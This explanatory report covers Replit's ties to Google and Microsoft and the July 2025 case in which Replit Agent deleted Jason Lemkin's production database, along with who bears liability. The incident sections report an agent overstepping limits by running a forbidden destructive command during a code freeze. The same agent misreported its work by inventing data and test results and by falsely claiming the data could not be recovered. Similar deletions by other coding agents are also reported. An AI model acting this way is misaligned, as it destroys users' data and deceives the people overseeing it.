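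Once Replit runs reliably on Azure and Amazon's cloud, it could have more leverage when its agreement with Google comes up for renewal, because it can credibly threaten to move some of its work. But it would still have to move the databases and published apps of millions of users, which is probably harder than starting new sandboxes elsewhere.

Some companies may not need to host their own copy of Replit. *Securely connect Replit to your private network* (Cuoci, 2026) describes Tunnels, which Replit introduced on November 11. The customer's IT staff run a small program inside the company network that opens an encrypted connection to Replit. They choose which databases and internal services each team's workspace can reach, without exposing them to the public internet. This is much simpler than hosting the platform, but Replit's machines handle private data, so it won't satisfy a company that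 requires everything to stay in its own cloud.

### How Google and Microsoft compare

Replit now has working relationships with both companies in most areas, but they are far from equal:

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Primary provider, and the default for published apps | Fabric apps, and Azure deployment in early access |
| Models | Resells Claude and supplies Gemini | No models of its own in Replit's July 2026 selector |
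| Sales | Marketplace since September 2025, joint selling since December 2025 | Azure Marketplace, under the July 2025 agreement |
| Competing products | Antigravity and Gemini CLI | GitHub Copilot, and Copilot for Fabric apps |

Replit would lose a route to large customers and several integrations if Microsoft ended their partnership, but most of its users wouldn't notice. If Google ended its partnership without warning, most published apps would go offline and Replit would have to find another way to access Claude. Google is unlikely to cut off a customer whose bills are growing. It is more likely to raise prices or put its sales effort behind Antigravity or Lovable.

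Microsoft has perhaps done more than Google to make Replit attractive to large companies, which want Agent to work with the data and permissions they already have. It named Replit its 2026 Partner of the Year for Startups in November. Neither company has published how much revenue its marketplace brings Replit, so it's unclear which is the more valuable seller.

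## The July 2025 database deletion and who answers for the agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people building business-software companies, tried making an app with Replit Agent. He enjoyed it at first. In a July 17 post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used". He had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, and at least another $200 the day before he posted.

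By July 18, Lemkin was complaining that Agent had been hiding bugs behind invented data and reports, and had misreported a test result. He had imposed what he called a code and action freeze, meaning Agent should change nothing without his permission, but Agent deleted the app's production database anyway. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles.

Agent also gave Lemkin false information about recovery, writing that Replit could not roll back the database and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin reported on July 19 that the rollback had worked.

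Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that he had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubted that a project built so quickly should be called "production". But Masad confirmed the main point on July 20, writing that Agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

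SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze. But in The Register's report, his remark about eleven warnings follows a complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have been against inventing data.

Agent's explanation of its own behaviour is even weaker evidence. When Lemkin questioned it, Agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, in response to an accusation, and the text may not match what led to the command. Agent was unreliable even on simpler facts about itself. In *When Claude 4.0?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, people who asked Agent which model it was running got the answers Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.5 while Replit was moving it to Claude 4.

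### What went wrong in each layer

One of Anthropic's models almost certainly issued the command. Replit had announced in May that Claude Sonnet 4 powered Agent, and The Stack reports that Lemkin's project used Sonnet 4 and the larger Claude Opus 4. Neither source identifies which model deleted the database.

Whichever it was, the model issued a destructive command that its user had forbidden. Replit's software may have contributed to this apparent failure of the model, because the software decides how much of a long conversation the model receives at each step. If it had shortened or dropped the freeze instruction by then, the model could not have followed it. The full record of the session would show whether this happened.

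The harness had a more obvious fault. One database served both the version of the app that Agent was editing and the live version, so Agent could delete live data during ordinary development work. Lemkin's company had not realised this: "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." The freeze existed only as text in the chat. According to a message quoted by SFist (2025), Agent had also disregarded another text instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Replit could have enforced both by removing Agent's write access to the database until Lemkin restored it.

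The database host was probably Neon, the Postgres company, and not Google. Two months before the deletion, Soto (2025) explained in *Replit App History* that Agent set up a Neon database for each app that needed one. Neon kept a history of every change, typically for up to seven days, and Replit used that history to restore code and data together. So the host carried out a valid command and probably also supplied the means of undoing it. Google may have only run the computers Agent worked on. Microsoft had announced its deal with Replit only ten days before the deletion.

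The reports in Fortune (2025), The Register, The Stack and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* don't quote Anthropic, Google or Microsoft on the incident. Only Replit publicly took the blame. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists Replit as both the developer and the deployer of the system involved.

### What Replit changed

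Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit also began giving each app separate databases for development and live data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the change was in beta the same month.

This is the most important change because it works however badly the model behaves. Agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the live one, according to Replit's *Development and production*. If Agent ran a command today to delete every customer of the hair salon, the owner would lose some test records but keep the real customer data.

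Separation took much longer for some older apps. Under the Neon system, copying an app also copied the connection to its database, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's data disappeared.

Agent can still cause the loss of live data indirectly. If it removes the salon's column of phone numbers from the development database because it judges the column redundant, Replit will remove the column from the live database too when the owner next publishes. Replit first flags changes that could destroy data, offers a temporary copy for testing, and waits for the owner's approval. These steps help, but an owner who has never worked with a database may approve a warning without understanding it. The read-only rule covers only databases that Replit manages. If an app stores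 its data with another company, what Agent can do there depends on the permissions of the password it uses.

Recovery has also become more complicated. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* explains that a rollback now leaves databases unchanged unless the user chooses to include the development database. Restoring the live database is a separate operation, so a user in Lemkin's position could roll back the app today and find the data still missing.

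Two other changes dealt with Lemkin's remaining complaints. Replit's release notes, *September 5, 2025* (2025), list Plan mode, which lets people discuss a project with Agent without changing it. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Masad blamed the false statement about recovery on Agent's lack of access to "the proper internal docs", and by August 1 Replit had given Agent its documentation. Access probably helps, but the lack of it can't be the whole explanation, because Agent asserted that it had destroyed every version, whereas missing documentation might only have left it with no answer about rollbacks.

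### Who bears the loss under the contracts

Replit publishes a table dividing responsibility between itself and its customers. These are the entries closest to what happened to Lemkin:

| Task | Responsible party |
|---|---|
| Writing prompts and instructions | Customer |
| Building and running the harness | Replit |
| Approving sensitive actions that Agent proposes | Customer |
| Reviewing the code that Agent writes | Customer |
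| Backing up databases that Replit manages | Replit |
| Keeping audit logs of the workspace | Replit |
| Reading those logs | Customer |

Under this division, the 2025 deletion was mainly Replit's responsibility. Lemkin gave the instruction, and Agent proposed nothing for him to approve. But the table does not cover actions Agent takes without asking. It assigns incidents on the platform to Replit and those that originate in customers' projects or data to customers, and a deletion by Agent could be either. The table does not mention the model provider.

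Whether Replit owes a customer money depends on the contract rather than the duties in the table. In its Commercial Agreement, dated February 26, Replit (2026) provides the platform "as is" but promises that it will perform materially as the documentation describes. That promise protects customers more than it did in 2025, because the documentation now rules out direct changes to live data. If Agent directly deleted a salon owner's live customer list, the owner could argue that Replit had broken the promise.

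The owner would not recover much, because the agreement caps Replit's liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the incident. On the Core plan, that is about $240 plus any usage charges. Lemkin had reported spending a little over $800 by July 17, so his maximum under the same terms would have been close to that. Even where Replit was negligent, the agreement also excludes lost profits and business interruption, which for most businesses would be the largest costs of losing a database.

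The terms on third-party lawsuits are lopsided too. Replit will defend a customer against claims that the platform or Agent's output infringes intellectual property, with several exceptions, but the customer must defend Replit if the customer's use of the platform harms a third party. If the salon's clients sued Replit over lost appointments, the salon might have to pay for Replit's defence.

The agreement is less clear about the model. Replit gives no warranty for "Third Party Services", which covers outside software and services it makes available through the platform. Claude could count as one because Anthropic makes it. But Replit sells Agent as its own product, and the customer never signs up for Claude, so a court might well treat the model as part of Replit's platform.

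People who use Replit for private projects have different terms. Since August 3, 2026, they have had to take disputes to individual arbitration and give up class actions, according to *Replit Terms of Service* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The site's *AI Output Disclaimer and User Responsibility* adds that users must check AI output themselves and that Replit accepts no liability for it. ConductAtlas found this kind of clause at 287 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so switching companies would rarely get a user better terms.

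The customer's contract is with Replit, which makes it hard to claim compensation from anyone else. Anthropic has commercial terms for companies that use Claude through its API and separate terms for people who subscribe to Claude, but someone who only uses Replit Agent is buying neither service. Companies that buy Replit through the Azure Marketplace are in a similar position, because the software's publisher, not Microsoft, normally sets the terms there. Replit's own contracts with Anthropic and Google aren't public, so it's unclear whether Replit could recover any money from them if it had to compensate a customer for a mistake by Claude.

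### What the law adds

California law governs Replit's Commercial Agreement. Since January 1, 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a case like Lemkin's today, neither Replit nor Anthropic could use that defense.

AB 316 doesn't settle which company pays. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or weren't the ones at fault. Replit could point to Claude's disregard of the instruction, and Anthropic could point to Replit's permissions. The law also doesn't change the cap in Replit's contract, and California courts are generally reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. AB 316 could even work against the salon owner, who also "used" the AI and so could not blame Agent's autonomy if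 a client sued.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in some respects. It treats software as a product, makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and stops companies from excluding that liability by contract. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Claude could count as a component of Agent, and an injured person could then claim directly from Anthropic.

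But the directive would not have helped Lemkin's company. Only natural persons can claim, and lost data counts only if nobody used it for professional purposes. That excludes SaaStr's records and the salon's customer list. A person who used Agent to build a family photo archive might have a claim if the photos were permanently lost. If a free rollback restored them, there would probably be no loss to compensate.

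The EU's AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives customers no right to compensation. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, two weeks after the deletion, with a longer deadline for models already on sale. A provider such as Anthropic must tell companies that build on its models what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but the deletion of one database that its owner recovered within about a day would hardly qualify. Systems in high-risk categories, such as software for hiring, carry heavier duties, but general programming isn't in one of those categories, so Replit's duties as a company building on these models are fairly light.

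For a business that loses data, then, the contract decides almost everything.

### Replit or the model provider

Replit has the greater responsibility for the 2025 deletion because it decided what Agent could reach. Its response is good evidence of this. Within days, Masad announced the separation of databases, which required no change to Claude. Since Replit could remove the danger that quickly by changing its own software, it could have done so before the deletion.

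The Stack put more of the blame on Lemkin, who had believed Agent's statement about rollbacks even though Replit's quick-start guide described the feature. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organisations should enforce the controls that professional developers already know. This is sound advice for a company with professional developers, but Replit was promoting its product with the story of an operations manager who had "0 coding skills". It can't reasonably expect such customers to know that testing and live data belong in separate databases.

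Model providers still have some responsibility, because restricting database access does not prevent an agent from inventing test results or falsely stating that data is unrecoverable. The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had accepted it and let the history expire. Replit can add checks and documentation, but only Anthropic can retrain Claude to follow instructions more reliably.

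Similar accidents with other products support this side of the argument. In 2026 a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's production database and its backups at the hosting firm Railway in nine seconds. The company's founder, posting as lifeof_jer, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Vanlightly, a software engineer, describes a July 2025 case in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted a user's files. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that the problem was "a generational technology issue across all models and companies".

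The Railway case also shows why permissions matter. A single request could erase both the database and its backups, which would be dangerous with any model or with a careless employee. A model provider can make such commands rarer, but it cannot reasonably promise that they will never happen or train a model to refuse all deletions, since users often want data deleted.

It would make sense for Replit to answer to the customer for whatever Agent does, and then seek a contribution from the model provider when tests trace the fault to the model. Replit could test this by replaying the session many times from just before the deletion, using several models in the same harness. If one model often deleted the database and the others rarely did, its provider would owe an explanation. If they all often did, the harness would be the likelier cause.

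### When nobody knows which model acted

Model routing makes it harder for customers to blame a model provider. Both of the models in Lemkin's project came from Anthropic. Today one job can pass between models from different companies, and a salon owner using Free Mode may not know which company's model made a mistake.

Routing also adds to Replit's responsibility. If Replit sends a risky database change to a cheap model that makes an error a stronger one would have avoided, the choice of model is part of the cause. Core and Pro subscribers who pick a model by hand make part of that choice themselves, though few of them can judge which model is safest with a database.

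Large customers have more control, because their administrators can approve a different list of models for each workspace. Replit turns open-source models off by default and requires administrators to keep at least one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google enabled. A company that lost confidence in Anthropic after a deletion could therefore block the Claude model involved, but could not exclude Anthropic altogether. It also can't set different rules for groups within one workspace, such as stricter ones for staff who handle customer data.

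These controls limit which models could have acted, but an investigator would still need to identify the one that did. Replit describes its audit logs as a record of who did what in a workspace. For an accident like Lemkin's, a useful log entry would give the command, the model that issued it, the instructions it had received and any human approval. Replit presumably has the model's name already, since its suppliers charge different prices for different models.
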